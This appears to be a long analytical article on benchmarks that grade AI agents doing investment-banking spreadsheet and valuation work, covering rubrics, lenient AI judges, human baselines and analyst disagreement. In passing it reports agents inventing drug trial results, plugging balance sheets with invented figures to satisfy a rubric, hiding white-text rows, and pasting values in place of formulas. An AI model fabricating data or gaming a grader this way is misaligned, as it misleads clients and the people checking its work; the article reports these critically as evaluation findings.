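| Instruction following | Files, assumptions and formats named in the prompt | 17% |
| Transparency and auditability | Sources and stated assumptions | 12% |
| Internal consistency | The same figures and names across tabs, slides and files | 10% |
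| Risk and compliance | Caveats, downsides and legal disclaimers | 1% |

Presentation has the most criteria, but technical correctness has the highest target weight.

The rubrics cover both substance and house style. One merger rubric requires the expected savings to flow correctly through the combined accounts. GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses, which overstated the merged company's sales and would mislead a client about the deal. A pitch-deck rubric requires the bank's standard blue palette. An agent failed that criterion by using Netflix's red as a main accent colour, a mistake a colleague could fix in minutes.

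A task on Uber shows how hard it is to grade assumptions. The agent has to value the company at the end of 2024, using a WACC of 12% and a terminal value of 15 times 2031 EBITDA. The published prompt gives no growth rates. The banker who wrote the task assumed revenue would grow 7% a year and operating costs 6%, although revenue had grown 18% in 2024. The banker's valuation of the whole business was $84,508.5 million, and a critical criterion accepts only answers within 5% of that.

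An agent that chose 8% revenue growth and kept everything else the same would forecast EBITDA of $14,522 million in 2031, compared with the banker's $9,770 million. The terminal value alone would then be worth

$$\frac{15 \times 14{,}522}{1.12^{6.5}} \approx \$104{,}300 \text{ million}$$

and the agent would fail. Claude Opus 4.6 assumed revenue growth of about 9% a year and improving margins, arrived at $174,712 million and did fail. Unless the task's files supply the growth rates, this criterion tests whether the agent happened to share one banker's forecast.

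The 5% margin also leaves little room for differences in method. The banker's total implies that he or she discounted the terminal value over 6.5 years. Many bankers would use seven, because the multiple applies to earnings for the full final year. Using seven years with the same forecasts gives about $80,600 million, which passes by less than half a per cent.

### A judge that opens the workbook

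The AI judge, which Lau and colleagues call Gandalf, is an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It has the same tools as the agent under test, plus notes on banking conventions. To mark Claude's Uber model, it ran a script that counted the formulas in the workbook and found none. In GPT-5.4's Raytheon model, it found assets of $162,861 million against liabilities and equity of $161,059 million. It traced the $1,802 million gap to GPT-5.4's omission of minority interest, the share of subsidiaries that belongs to outside investors. Marking one task costs about 50 cents and takes seven minutes.

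To test the judge, two bankers marked 1,356 criteria and a third settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with the settled verdicts 88.2% of the time, which puts it between the two bankers, at 90.9% and 85.8%, though the bankers' own marks had helped to determine those verdicts. The other headline figure, 84.6%, is how often the two bankers agreed with each other, so comparing it with the judge's 88.2% misleadingly makes the judge look better than a banker.

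Its mistakes lean towards leniency. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that a deliverable had failed, but failed only 6.7% of those it had met. If a deliverable truly meets a share *q* of its criteria, the judge should report

$$0.933\,q + 0.186\,(1-q)$$

If these error rates hold across the benchmark, a reported 58% would correspond to a true share of about 53%. The judge is most lenient on instruction following, where it passed 39.6% of the criteria it should have failed.

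A pass-or-fail mark also doesn't show how bad a failure is. One critical criterion requires all calculated and forecast values to be formulas. The Uber model with no formulas lost ten points on this criterion, and so did the Raytheon model, for which the judge's evidence was a single typed-in net income figure.

### What a score of 58 means for GPT-5.4

Lau and colleagues tested nine models three times on each task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average rubric score, 58.1%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 56.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.2%. Grok 4 scored 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.4%. On stricter measures, GPT-5.4 does much worse:

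| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 58.1% |
| Tasks scoring above 80, the threshold for "acceptable" | 16% |
| Tasks above the threshold in all three runs | 13% |
| Tasks passing every critical criterion | 2% |
| Deliverables that bankers rated "sendable as-is" | 0% |

The second and third rows are close together because GPT-5.4's successes are concentrated in a small group of tasks that it can do fairly dependably. If it had an independent 16% chance on every task, it would pass all three runs on 0.4% of them. A bank could make use of this concentration if it knew in advance which tasks GPT-5.4 can do dependably.

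The 16% and the 2% are harder to reconcile. Bankers had reviewed each critical criterion to confirm that failing it would make a file unacceptable to share with clients, yet at least seven in eight of GPT-5.4's "acceptable" deliverables failed one or more. This is partly because the two measures use different standards. A file can need only light edits before it goes to a vice president and still contain an error that makes it unfit to send to a client.

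Errors by the judge also push the 2% down. Suppose a rubric has 20 critical criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 6.7% of the criteria a file meets. A perfect file would then pass all 20 only 25% of the time (0.933²⁰). At the judge's lower error rate on technical criteria, it would pass all 20 48% of the time. The true share of files without a critical fault could therefore be several times 2%, though still small.

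The last row comes from bankers who rated work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without using the rubrics. There is no human figure to compare it with, because nobody reports how often bankers would judge another banker's first draft ready to send as is. That figure might be low too, since junior bankers' drafts usually go through several rounds of comments.

### Where the threshold comes from

For those ratings, 21 bankers made 172 assessments. They chose from five grades: unusable, needs major rework, needs moderate edits, needs light edits, and sendable as-is. Lau and colleagues counted the top two grades as acceptable, and then looked for the rubric score *T* that best separated acceptable work from the rest. They measured this by relative risk:

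$$\text{Relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score} \ge T)}{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score} < T)}$$

A score of 80 was the best threshold for predicting whether a banker would find a file acceptable. Files that scored at least 80 were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as files that scored less. The threshold was nearly as good a predictor as another banker's opinion, since a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to call a file acceptable if the first had done so.

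That comparison depends on how well bankers predict one another's grades, which is not very well. When one banker gave a file one of the better grades, another agreed well under half the time. The 3.35 is also probably a little too high, because Lau and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best result on the same ratings.

A ratio of 3.35 also does not establish how many high-scoring files are acceptable. If bankers would accept 10% of the files scoring below 80, they would accept 33.5% of those above it. With 16% of files above the threshold, about 14% of all files would be acceptable, which is close to the published pass rate. But more than half of the acceptable files would have scored below 80. The pass rate can therefore be close to the share of a model's files that bankers would accept, even if the threshold misclassifies many of the individual files a banker has to decide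 whether to send.

A file that isn't acceptable can still save time. The Decoder reports that more than half of the bankers said they would start from the AI's output instead of from scratch.

### Whether bankers prefer the higher-scoring model

Lau and colleagues also showed bankers pairs of AI deliverables for the same task without naming the models. The table shows how often the bankers preferred the model with the higher rubric score, excluding ties.

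| Comparison | Score gap | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 pairs) | 27 points | 100% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 pairs) | 5 points | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

The scores clearly reflect large differences in quality. For the closer pair, 75.9% is probably 22 of 29 decisions, so the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%. Formatting preferences split almost evenly, which fits the lower weights senior bankers wanted for presentation.

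If "higher score" refers to the average over the whole benchmark, these percentages are GPT-5.4's win rates. They would then show that bankers rank the models in the same order as the rubric scores, but not that bankers prefer the higher-scoring file on a particular task.

When Lau and colleagues questioned the bankers afterwards, many admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether key cells contained formulas. This makes the bankers' preferences a weaker test of the rubrics, because when the two disagree, the banker may have missed something.

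### How the files fail

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for client readiness, 63%, and its files looked promising, but most key values in its spreadsheets were typed in rather than calculated with formulas. Its predecessor had the same fault. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on client and marketing materials (60.3% to 58.8%) but lower on financial modelling (49.0% to 57.5%). A manager who judged the two models by how their files look would probably choose the wrong one for a valuation.

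GPT-5.4 sometimes did the same thing. When a banker wanted a model of Datadog buying the software company PagerDuty under three financing plans, GPT-5.4 wrote a Python function for inserting Excel formulas and never used it. Instead, it did all the calculations in Python and pasted the results into the file, which scored 22 out of 100.

To find out where GPT-5.4's attempts went wrong, Lau and colleagues had a language model find the earliest clear mistake in each failed attempt. They then sorted the mistakes into four groups with some human review:

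| First clear mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or formulas | 41% | A script for a one-page Zoom profile crashed on a command that doesn't exist, so the agent deleted the line and left the table unstyled |
| Faulty financial reasoning | 27% | Applying a price-earnings multiple to a company with no earnings |
| Giving up on data | 18% | The agent repeated failed requests for bond filings, then went ahead with one document out of five |
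| Invented data | 13% | The agent found no source for a drug and filled in trial results anyway |

The shares are approximate because a model did most of the sorting. They measure how often each mistake came first, not how much harm it did. Invented trial results in a neat comparison table are harder for a reader to notice than missing table styling, because they look as reliable as the real results beside them.

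Scores also varied by type of work. The nine AI models averaged 57.5% on lists of possible buyers or takeover targets, 47.2% on DCFs, 42.7% on comparable-company tables and 35.2% on merger models. Some of these groups are small, with only five buyer or target lists and six merger models, but work in which many figures depend on one another seems to be harder.

### What extra instructions and software change

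Lau and colleagues suspected that models lacked banking knowledge more than general ability. They had task authors add definitions, conventions and ways of reasoning to the prompts, then guidance on layout and labels. Both additions raised scores significantly. Bankers could therefore get better work from the same models by including this information in their requests, though writing it would take up some of the time saved.

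The experiment probably overstates the value of general banking knowledge, because the people who wrote the hints had also written the tasks and rubrics. An author who knows that a rubric checks tab names will tend to mention them in the hints. A fairer test would use hints from bankers who had never seen the rubric. Developers are also trying to build general banking knowledge into the models. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, for example, describes training data based on the work of the company's own finance analysts.

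Changing the harness made much less difference to scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2% in three harnesses, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5% and 56.7%. Costs varied more, with GPT-5.2 averaging $1.10 per attempt in the cheapest harness with published costs and $2.32 in another, where its work was no better.

### Scores for newer models

The AI developer MiniMax tested its M3 model on the public tasks after the benchmark came out. LLM Stats, a website that collects model scores, lists M3's score as 76.1%, 18 points above GPT-5.4's score in the original study. M3's is the only BankerToolBench score on the site.

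The two scores are not comparable. MiniMax used its own M2.7 model as the judge, while the original study used Gemini 3 Flash, and MiniMax doesn't say whether M2.7 could inspect formulas. A lenient judge could account for the whole gap, but if GPT-5.4's files truly meet about 53% of their criteria, the judge would have to pass roughly half of the failed criteria to report 76%. M3 may well be better than GPT-5.4 at this work, but these scores don't show by how much.

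Handshake AI has also published the tasks and rubrics, so later models may have seen them in training. Lau and colleagues have kept many similar tasks private to check for this. Running M3 on those tasks with the original judge would show how much of the 18-point difference remains.

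## Spreadsheet benchmarks that mark against one expert's workbook

Software can compare a workbook with an expert's version cell by cell, but it can't compare pitch decks that way. Half of the score in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) comes from this kind of comparison. The benchmark has 103 tasks, including LBO, DCF and merger models, and each would take a human expert at least five hours. The published results come from 51 tasks that Vals AI keeps private.

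For each task, a finance expert builds a complete workbook, which other experts review. In Template mode, the agent receives that workbook stripped of its values and formulas and must fill it in. Its score is the share of graded cells whose values match the expert's. In Scratch mode, the agent gets the same instructions but no template, and an AI judge (GPT-5.4 Mini) checks the numbers, formulas and presentation against a rubric. Vals AI doesn't report how often this judge agrees with experts.

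The two modes can rank models differently. Grok 4.5 beats Gemini 3.5 Flash by 67.3% to 64.0% in Scratch mode but loses by 38.3% to 62.5% in Template mode. Vals AI explains that Template mode requires the expert's exact structure, which weaker models struggle to follow. The strongest models do better with the template, probably because its labels show which intermediate figures the expert calculated. The Template scores are more relevant to a bank with its own house templates.

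On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, less than a point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and one point ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of customer data but 70% on both LBOs and DCFs, where an early error affects everything after it. GPT-6 Luna scored 68.5% at 14 cents per task, nearly matching Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.4% at $12.06. Vals AI warns that even high-scoring work is incomplete and not ready for clients.

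### How sound formulas produce wrong numbers

In Scratch mode, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% of formula checks but only 61% of number checks. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong value. In this invented example, the agent copies last year's revenue from the wrong column and does everything else correctly:

| Cell | How the workbook gets it | Expert's value | Agent's value | Formula check | Number check |
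|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's revenue | Typed in | $500m | $480m | – | Fail |
| Next year's revenue | Last year's × 1.05 | $525m | $504m | Pass | Fail |
| EBITDA | 20% of next year's revenue | $105m | $100.8m | Pass | Fail |
| Value of the business | 10 × EBITDA | $1,050m | $1,008m | Pass | Fail |
| Value of the shares | Minus $300m of net debt | $750m | $708m | Pass | Fail |
| Price per share | Divided by 50m shares | $15.00 | $14.16 | Pass | Fail |

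The workbook passes all five formula checks and fails all six number checks, so it scores 45% if every check counts equally. Correcting one cell would raise the score to 100%. An agent that pasted in the expert's six values without formulas would score 55%, although its workbook would be useless once somebody changed an assumption.

A modest error rate in the inputs can therefore cause many wrong outputs. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 131 financial spreadsheet tasks, found similar mistakes in low-scoring workbooks. Agents added cash payments they should have subtracted, used figures from the wrong year, entered 5% as 5.0, or discounted cash flows from the wrong end of the year.

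Newer models have improved only slightly on Vals AI's number checks. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 64% of them, three points more than Opus 4.8. Its gain in presentation is larger, from 74% to 81%. These rates probably leave out tasks for which an agent submitted nothing that could be marked. Claude Haiku 5.5 passes 69% of number checks, 87% of formula checks and 81% of presentation checks, but its Scratch score is only 53.5%, and an average of the three rates over the same workbooks could not be lower than all of them.

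Checking only the final values can also pass a faulty workbook. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude had to total a company's last four quarters. Claude selected a range that was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the total still came out right. In another task, Claude ran a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows outside the spreadsheet and pasted in the results. An AI judge that inspected the formulas caught both faults.

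Comparing only values, as Vals AI's Template mode does, would miss results that were pasted in rather than calculated. Vals AI partly guards against this by including some tasks with a switch between optimistic, normal and pessimistic scenarios, and checking the values in each. Pasted numbers would not change with the scenario.

### Criteria that change the inputs

Kundurthy and colleagues apply the same idea more widely. Their judge changes an input, recalculates the workbook and checks whether the output matches the correct new value, usually to within 2%. When editing existing workbooks, five leading models passed 49–68% of formula checks, 20–48% of number checks and 15–37% of these input-change checks.

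A workbook can fail even if it updates correctly, so the low pass rates don't prove that most of the workbooks fail to update. In the invented example, raising the multiple from 10 to 11 should change the share price to $17.10. The agent's workbook gives $16.18 and fails, even though every formula responds correctly. Separately checking whether the output changes by the right amount for the workbook's own inputs would distinguish a typed-in value from a wrong starting figure.

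These criteria also need careful review. Kundurthy and colleagues illustrate the method with a criterion under which raising WACC from 8.5% to 10% should increase the value of the business from $3,820 million to about $4,205 million. In an ordinary DCF, a higher WACC lowers the value. This may be only a careless illustration, but every correct workbook would fail a real criterion like it.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted BlueFin's criteria, and finance reviewers checked and refined them. Kundurthy and colleagues dropped an early design's separate sections for structure and input accuracy because these gave too much credit for copying one template and penalised valid alternatives. Some of the remaining criteria explicitly accept two methods. For instance, an investor's ownership share can be calculated from its contribution and the terms of the deal, or by subtracting the other partner's share from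 100%.

The penalties for faults made Grok 4.20 look more careful than GPT-5.5 on editing tasks. Grok avoided 49% of the listed faults, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5, mainly because it produced less work that could contain errors.

### How accurate the judges are

GPT-5.4, the judge in BlueFin, did about as well as human agreement would allow. Experts marked 384 criteria and apparently agreed with one another at 0.826 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Against their consensus, the judge had a macro-F1 of 0.839, an accuracy score that gives passes and fails equal weight.

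MBABench's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 92% of 408 expert annotations. The published results cover only 12 workbooks from four tasks, each marked on 17 criteria. This makes 204 verdicts, so the experts probably annotated each one twice. Yen and colleagues also planted errors in correct workbooks. The judge found nearly all of them but missed both faults in absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at the same cell when somebody copies it. A formula with this fault can look correct until somebody copies it to extend the forecast by a year.

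This checking takes a lot of work. Yen and colleagues had five people with business degrees or finance experience spend more than 700 hours refining the criteria, planting errors and annotating workbooks.

### Professionals marked on the same rubrics

Vals AI has no human score to compare with its models' 77%. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides one for similar work. It has 25 tasks, five each for LBOs, DCFs, mergers, linked forecasts of a company's three financial statements, and models of whether a borrower can repay its debts.

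A finance professional designed the rubrics, which have up to 140 criteria. Many criteria have several scoring levels instead of pass or fail. A workbook can earn 50 points for using permitted sources, for example, but only 20 if one label is imprecise. Mistakes that take longer to repair generally lose more points. A workbook fails the validity gate and scores zero if it uses the wrong filing or fiscal year, or contains only typed-in values.

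Professionals with two to five years' experience who had not helped build the benchmark completed ten of its 25 tasks. They took an average of 18.3 hours per task, with a range of 6.5 to 35, whereas the original estimates for all 25 tasks averaged 12.5 hours. Both the professionals and the models had the rubric while they worked.

| | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
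| Tasks on which the professional scored higher | – | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Workbooks easier to rebuild than to repair | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |

The professionals beat GPT-5.4 by 6.3 points and Opus 4.6 by 15.4. Their lead over GPT-5.4 is uncertain because it varied widely by task. They were 28 points ahead on a model of Rackspace, a cloud-computing company, and nearly eight behind on Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Shockwave. Given that variation, the 95% confidence interval for their average lead is about −2 to 14 points, so the two could be level. The interval for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 26 points, which is much stronger evidence that the professionals were better.

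The human and AI workbooks also had different graders. A finance expert marked the professionals' work, while trained data annotators marked the models' work and a finance analyst verified their scorecards. Krumdick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between the annotators' scores and the lead expert's, but two graders' scores would correlate perfectly even if one gave every workbook five points more than the other. A gap of six points could therefore be partly due to the different graders.

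The professionals may also have been able to do better, since they were unpaid volunteers and couldn't use the Excel plug-ins they normally rely on. Most of their weaknesses were in judgement, such as applying a flat growth rate without saying why. The models more often failed at the mechanics. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard Excel data table. Others balanced the balance sheet with invented figures, a real case of the plug in the opening example. They had been shown the rubric, which rewarded a balanced sheet.

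Comparing the models with the human baseline would have been misleading if an AI judge had marked the models but not the professionals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the rubrics, gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% across all 25 tasks. The professionals scored 77.2%, so these marks would suggest that both models had outperformed them. The larger set of tasks may account for part of the difference, but Krumdick and colleagues found that the judge consistently overrated the models. Giving the judge the rubric raised its correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.63.

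### OpenAI's internal score

OpenAI has its own benchmark of spreadsheet modelling tasks that a junior investment-banking analyst might do. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a mean score of 87.3% for GPT-5.4, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI does not say there how many tasks the benchmark has, who wrote the marking standard, whether that standard is a rubric, or whether people or an AI judge applied it.

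The missing details matter because results from outside OpenAI look so different. On BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 scored 58.1% and led GPT-5.2 by two points, compared with 19 on OpenAI's tasks. Those tasks may be easier, or may concentrate on spreadsheet skills that improved in GPT-5.4. Lenient grading could also raise the scores. Without the rubrics, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, or what an analyst would score.

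### Which cells have one right answer

Some cells must be the same in every correct workbook. Vals AI's public sample task is an analysis of a software company's customers, and one check requires revenue of $24,640 from one group of customers in December 2019. The figure follows entirely from the data and the definitions in the prompt, so an exact match is a fair test.

FrontierFinance's LBO of the games company Electronic Arts has some cells with one correct value and others that depend on judgement. The prompt sets the offer at $210 a share for 260 million shares, so the shares must cost $54,600 million. It sets the benchmark interest rate at 3.7% and the margin on the main loan at 4.5 points, so the interest rate on that loan must be 8.2% a year. Past revenue must match the company's filings. But the agent must use its own judgement for the operating forecasts and explain each one.

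Those forecasts affect nearly every result the buyer cares about. The prompt assumes that the buyer sells the company at the same multiple of EBITDA that it paid, so the company's value grows in line with EBITDA. Over five years, 5% annual growth multiplies the value by 1.28 and 8% growth multiplies it by 1.47. The second result is 15% higher, even though both workbooks could be free of mechanical errors. A criterion that allowed a 2% difference in the final value would accept only growth rates within about 0.4 percentage points of the expert's.

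A second analyst has even less room to differ on the discount rate. If the expert uses a WACC of 8% and permanent growth of 2%, as in the opening DCF example, the second analyst's WACC must be between about 7.9% and 8.1% to give a value within 2% of the expert's.

Graders can still check the mechanics exactly. They can put the expert's growth and discount rates into the agent's workbook, much as BlueFin's judge already changes inputs, and recalculate it. If the workbook then produces the expert's valuation, it has the right structure and historical data, whatever the agent originally assumed. Those original assumptions need a separate mark for how well the evidence supports them. One expert's choice is a poor standard for that mark, since the practising analysts whose workbooks went into GAUGE often valued the same company quite differently.

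## GAUGE and the disagreement among professional analysts

Before they designed GAUGE, Lu and colleagues measured how much professional analysts disagree. They had 137 workbooks on 65 companies, with two or three built independently for each company. They marked each workbook against every other workbook on the same company, using the other as the reference answer. This gave 158 directed pairs, where marking A against B counts separately from marking B against A.

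The marking covered nine quantities, and a pair's score is the share on which the two workbooks agreed. Each quantity had its own tolerance. For example, revenue forecasts had to be within 5% of the reference, the share price within 10%, and WACC within 50 basis points (half a percentage point). Many workbooks left out some of the nine, so Lu and colleagues kept only the 108 directed pairs with at least three quantities in common.

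The median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of the pairs scored below 0.70. The pass rates for each quantity were:

| Quantity | Pass rate | Pass rate with tolerances tripled | Directed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 90% | 82 |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% | 43 |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% | 86 |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% | 100 |
| Beta | 27% | 67% | 96 |
| Long-run growth | 27% | 47% | 30 |
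| Share price | 24% | 53% | 34 |
| WACC | 13% | 56% | 122 |

Analysts agree most on figures they can look up, such as the risk-free rate, which comes from government bond yields. They agree less on WACC, which combines several estimates that each analyst makes differently. The median gap between two analysts was 147 basis points for WACC and 25% for the share price. In the most divergent tenth of pairs, the gaps were at least 374 basis points and 107%.

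*Resolving Estimation Ambiguity* (Décaire, Sosyura and Wittry, 2024) found a similar pattern in over 40,000 valuation models from large brokerage firms. Two analysts covering the same company at the same time differed on WACC by an average of 140 basis points. Nearly all US valuations took the risk-free rate from the ten-year Treasury bond, so most of the disagreement came from beta and the equity risk premium. To estimate beta, 40% of analysts used five years of monthly share returns and 32% used two.

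Wider tolerances help less than one might expect. The median score rises to 0.50 when they double, 0.67 when they triple and 0.80 when they quadruple. Even with quadrupled tolerances, a third of the pairs score below 0.70, and the share-price test is nearly useless because it accepts anything from $6 to $14 when the reference price is $10.

Some of the disagreement could come from workbooks built at different times. Lu and colleagues checked this by keeping only the 42 directed pairs that used data from the same fiscal year, and the median was again 0.33. None of the 14 share-price comparisons in that group agreed within 10%, while about 8 of the 20 comparisons across different years did. These share-price figures are based on very little data, since the 14 comparisons are probably seven pairs of workbooks counted in both directions.

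The audit doesn't show which analyst was right, or how much of the disagreement was error. A professional also wouldn't score 0.33 on a benchmark like BankerToolBench, where most of the criteria concern things other than WACC or share price. In FrontierFinance, professionals averaged 77.2% against rubrics that someone else had designed. But most experts would fail a criterion that required another expert's WACC or share price.

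### One pair, marked both ways

In this invented example, two analysts value the same company and differ by close to the typical amounts. Both expect free cash flow of $100 million next year and growth of 2% a year after that, and both use a risk-free rate of 4%. The company has $500 million of net debt and 50 million shares. Its financing is 80% equity and 20% debt, and the debt costs 4% after tax.

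The first analyst uses a beta of 1.0 and an equity risk premium of 5%. The second uses 1.2 and 5.5%. Their discount rates are

$$WACC_1 = 0.8\,(4\% + 1.0 \times 5\%) + 0.2 \times 4\% = 8.00\%$$

$$WACC_2 = 0.8\,(4\% + 1.2 \times 5.5\%) + 0.2 \times 4\% = 9.28\%$$

and their share prices are

$$P_1 = \frac{100/(0.08-0.02)-500}{50} = \$23.33 \qquad P_2 = \frac{100/(0.0928-0.02)-500}{50} = \$17.47$$

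Their forecasts for next year's revenue are $1,000 million and $1,030 million. If these three quantities are the only ones that both workbooks state, the results are:

| Tolerances | Second analyst marked against the first | First analyst marked against the second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Doubled | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Tripled | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Quadrupled | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

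At the standard tolerances, only revenue passes, so each analyst scores 0.33 against the other's answer key, even though they agree on the cash flows and differ modestly on the company's risk. The two columns differ when tolerances triple because the gap between $17.47 and $23.33 is 25% of the higher figure but 34% of the lower one.

The Agentic Analyst's *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading* describes an extreme case of such an answer key. It comes from a benchmark by the company Samaya that is also called FrontierFinance but is unrelated to the one above. A question about Norwegian Cruise Line has 199 criteria, and 191 of them reproduce a single analyst's debt model cell by cell. The article's author competes with Samaya, but the answer key is public, so readers can check the claim.

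### How GAUGE marks a workbook

Lu and colleagues built GAUGE from 1,001 valuation workbooks that practising analysts made for commercial work. Each of its 196 tasks gives the agent three years of a company's accounts, a share price and a valuation date, but no forecasts by other analysts. The agent must deliver a workbook with eleven named sheets, a short investment memo, and a file listing the source of every key assumption.

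GAUGE has 56 criteria. Code checks 29 of them, such as whether past revenue matches the accounts and whether the cash flow statement agrees with the balance sheet. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 23 qualitative ones, such as whether the revenue forecast follows from prices and volumes. It scores each one five times, and the majority result counts. Numerical rules are used for the other four: WACC, the valuation multiples, the forecast profit margin, and whether different parts of the business have different margins.

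Each criterion gets 0 (fail), 1 (pass) or 2 (excellent), worth 0, 60 or 100 points. Code checks can only pass or fail, so they earn 60 at most. GAUGE averages the points within small groups of criteria, then averages the groups within each of five areas, then averages the areas. Criteria that don't apply to a company drop out. The final score is

$$\text{Score} = \min\Bigl(\underset{\text{areas}}{\text{mean}}\ \underset{\text{groups}}{\text{mean}}\ \underset{\text{criteria}}{\text{mean}}\ \phi(s),\ \ \text{lowest ceiling triggered}\Bigr)$$

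where *s* is the mark on a criterion and *φ* converts it into points. An agent that fails to produce a valid workbook gets zero for the task.

GAUGE accepts a range of WACCs. It extends the WACC in the task's workbook by 374 basis points in both directions, the gap found in the most divergent tenth of analyst pairs, then keeps only the part of that range between the industry's 10th and 90th percentiles. Suppose the workbook's WACC is 8% and the industry's range is 7% to 10.5%. The first range is 4.26% to 11.74%, so any WACC in the overlap, 7% to 10.5%, gets full marks. A WACC outside the overlap gets a pass if it is within half the overlap's width of either end, which here means between 5.25% and 12.25%. Both analysts in the invented pair would get full marks.

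For valuation multiples, GAUGE gives full marks within 20% of the author's own price-to-earnings and enterprise-value-to-EBITDA ratios. The rule for profit margins is narrower. An agent must be within 1.5 percentage points of the author's forecast (or 8% of it, if that is more) for full marks, and within 4 points or 20% for a pass. This is the single-reference marking that Lu and colleagues criticise, with a second tier added. Their audit did not cover margins, so it is unknown how many professionals would pass.

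GAUGE deals with analysts' disagreement mainly by giving few points to the four rules that cover the numbers they disagree about. The WACC rule, for example, is one of two criteria in its group, which is one of four groups in one of five areas, so it is worth at most 2.5 points of the final score (100 ÷ 40). Workbooks also often lack the data a rule needs. GAUGE could apply the WACC rule to 801 of the 1,011 workbooks that agents completed, but the margin rule to only 270. Removing all four rules leaves the ranking of agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.965, where 1 means the same order.

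### Eight faults that cap the score

Without a validity gate, a workbook that doesn't balance would lose only 1.2 points for it (60 ÷ 50) when every criterion applies. GAUGE has eight gates:

| Fault | Ceiling | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast depends on later information | 35 | 0% | 0% |
| The balance sheet does not balance | 40 | 8% | 40% |
| Cash differs between statements | 45 | 0% | 2% |
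| Over 10% of forecast cells are typed in | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| A cited source cell is empty or missing | 50 | 2% | 2% |
| Business segments do not add up to the total | 55 | 0% | 4% |
| A circular calculation does not resolve | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| The step from business value to share value is wrong | 60 | 0% | 4% |

The last two columns show how often each agent's completed workbooks had the fault. Most of these gates also cap the score for the area where the fault occurs.

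DeepSeek v4-flash's valuation of Verizon shows why the ceilings matter. The workbook passed 24 of its 25 scored criteria (96%). All its forecast cells were formulas, and cash agreed between the statements in every year. But assets differed from liabilities plus equity by $83 billion in the first forecast year and $96 billion in the fifth, more than a fifth of Verizon's assets. GAUGE's average score for the file was 69.6, which the gate reduced to 40.

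The agent had built a tab to test whether the balance sheet balances but never ran it. When recalculated, the tab shows FAIL for all five years. The memo also gives a share value of $35 to $42, while the workbook's labelled answer is $108.57. GAUGE has a criterion for such contradictions, but the file failed only the balance-sheet criterion, so the contradiction in share values was evidently not penalized.

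Removing the gates reverses the ranking of 11 pairs of agents, and in 10 of them the agent that moves ahead has more gated workbooks than the other.

### Fifty-five people on the same tasks

To compare the agents' scores with people's, Lu and colleagues had 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students do three GAUGE tasks each. The participants received the same files as the agents, had to deliver the same three items and could not use the internet. In July 2026, 24 agents attempted 48 of the tasks once each, and Claude Fable 5 did best.

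| | Score | Mechanical criteria passed | Judgement criteria passed | Workbooks with a gated fault | Tasks completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% | 100% | 200 min |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% | 94% | 243 min |
| Finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% | 81% | 273 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 93% | 78% | 10% | 100% | 8 min |

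The three human groups hardly overlap. The lowest-scoring senior averaged 83.8, and the highest-scoring junior averaged 76.6. Fable 5 scored below all 12 seniors and 15 of the 18 juniors. Claude Opus 4.8 came second among the agents with 49.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol came third with 46.5.

People could take as long as they liked, while agents had 30 minutes and 50 rounds of tool use per attempt. (The eight minutes for Fable 5 come from the run records, but the study's summary table gives 20.) Lu and colleagues also switched off extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, in every model that allowed it. Fable 5 doesn't, so it could think at length while Opus 4.8 could not. The agents' scores are therefore a lower bound on what these models can do, and Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 may partly reflect the settings.

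### Human scores that the formula cannot produce

The seniors' score of 88.3 is higher than the published formula allows. Just over half of all scored criteria are code checks, which earn at most 60 points each. If all 56 criteria applied, a workbook that passed every code check and was excellent on every other criterion would score about 79. Dropping criteria that don't apply can raise this limit by only a few points. But 17% of the seniors' workbooks triggered a gate and so scored 60 or less, which means the others would have to average at least 94 to produce an overall score of 88.3.

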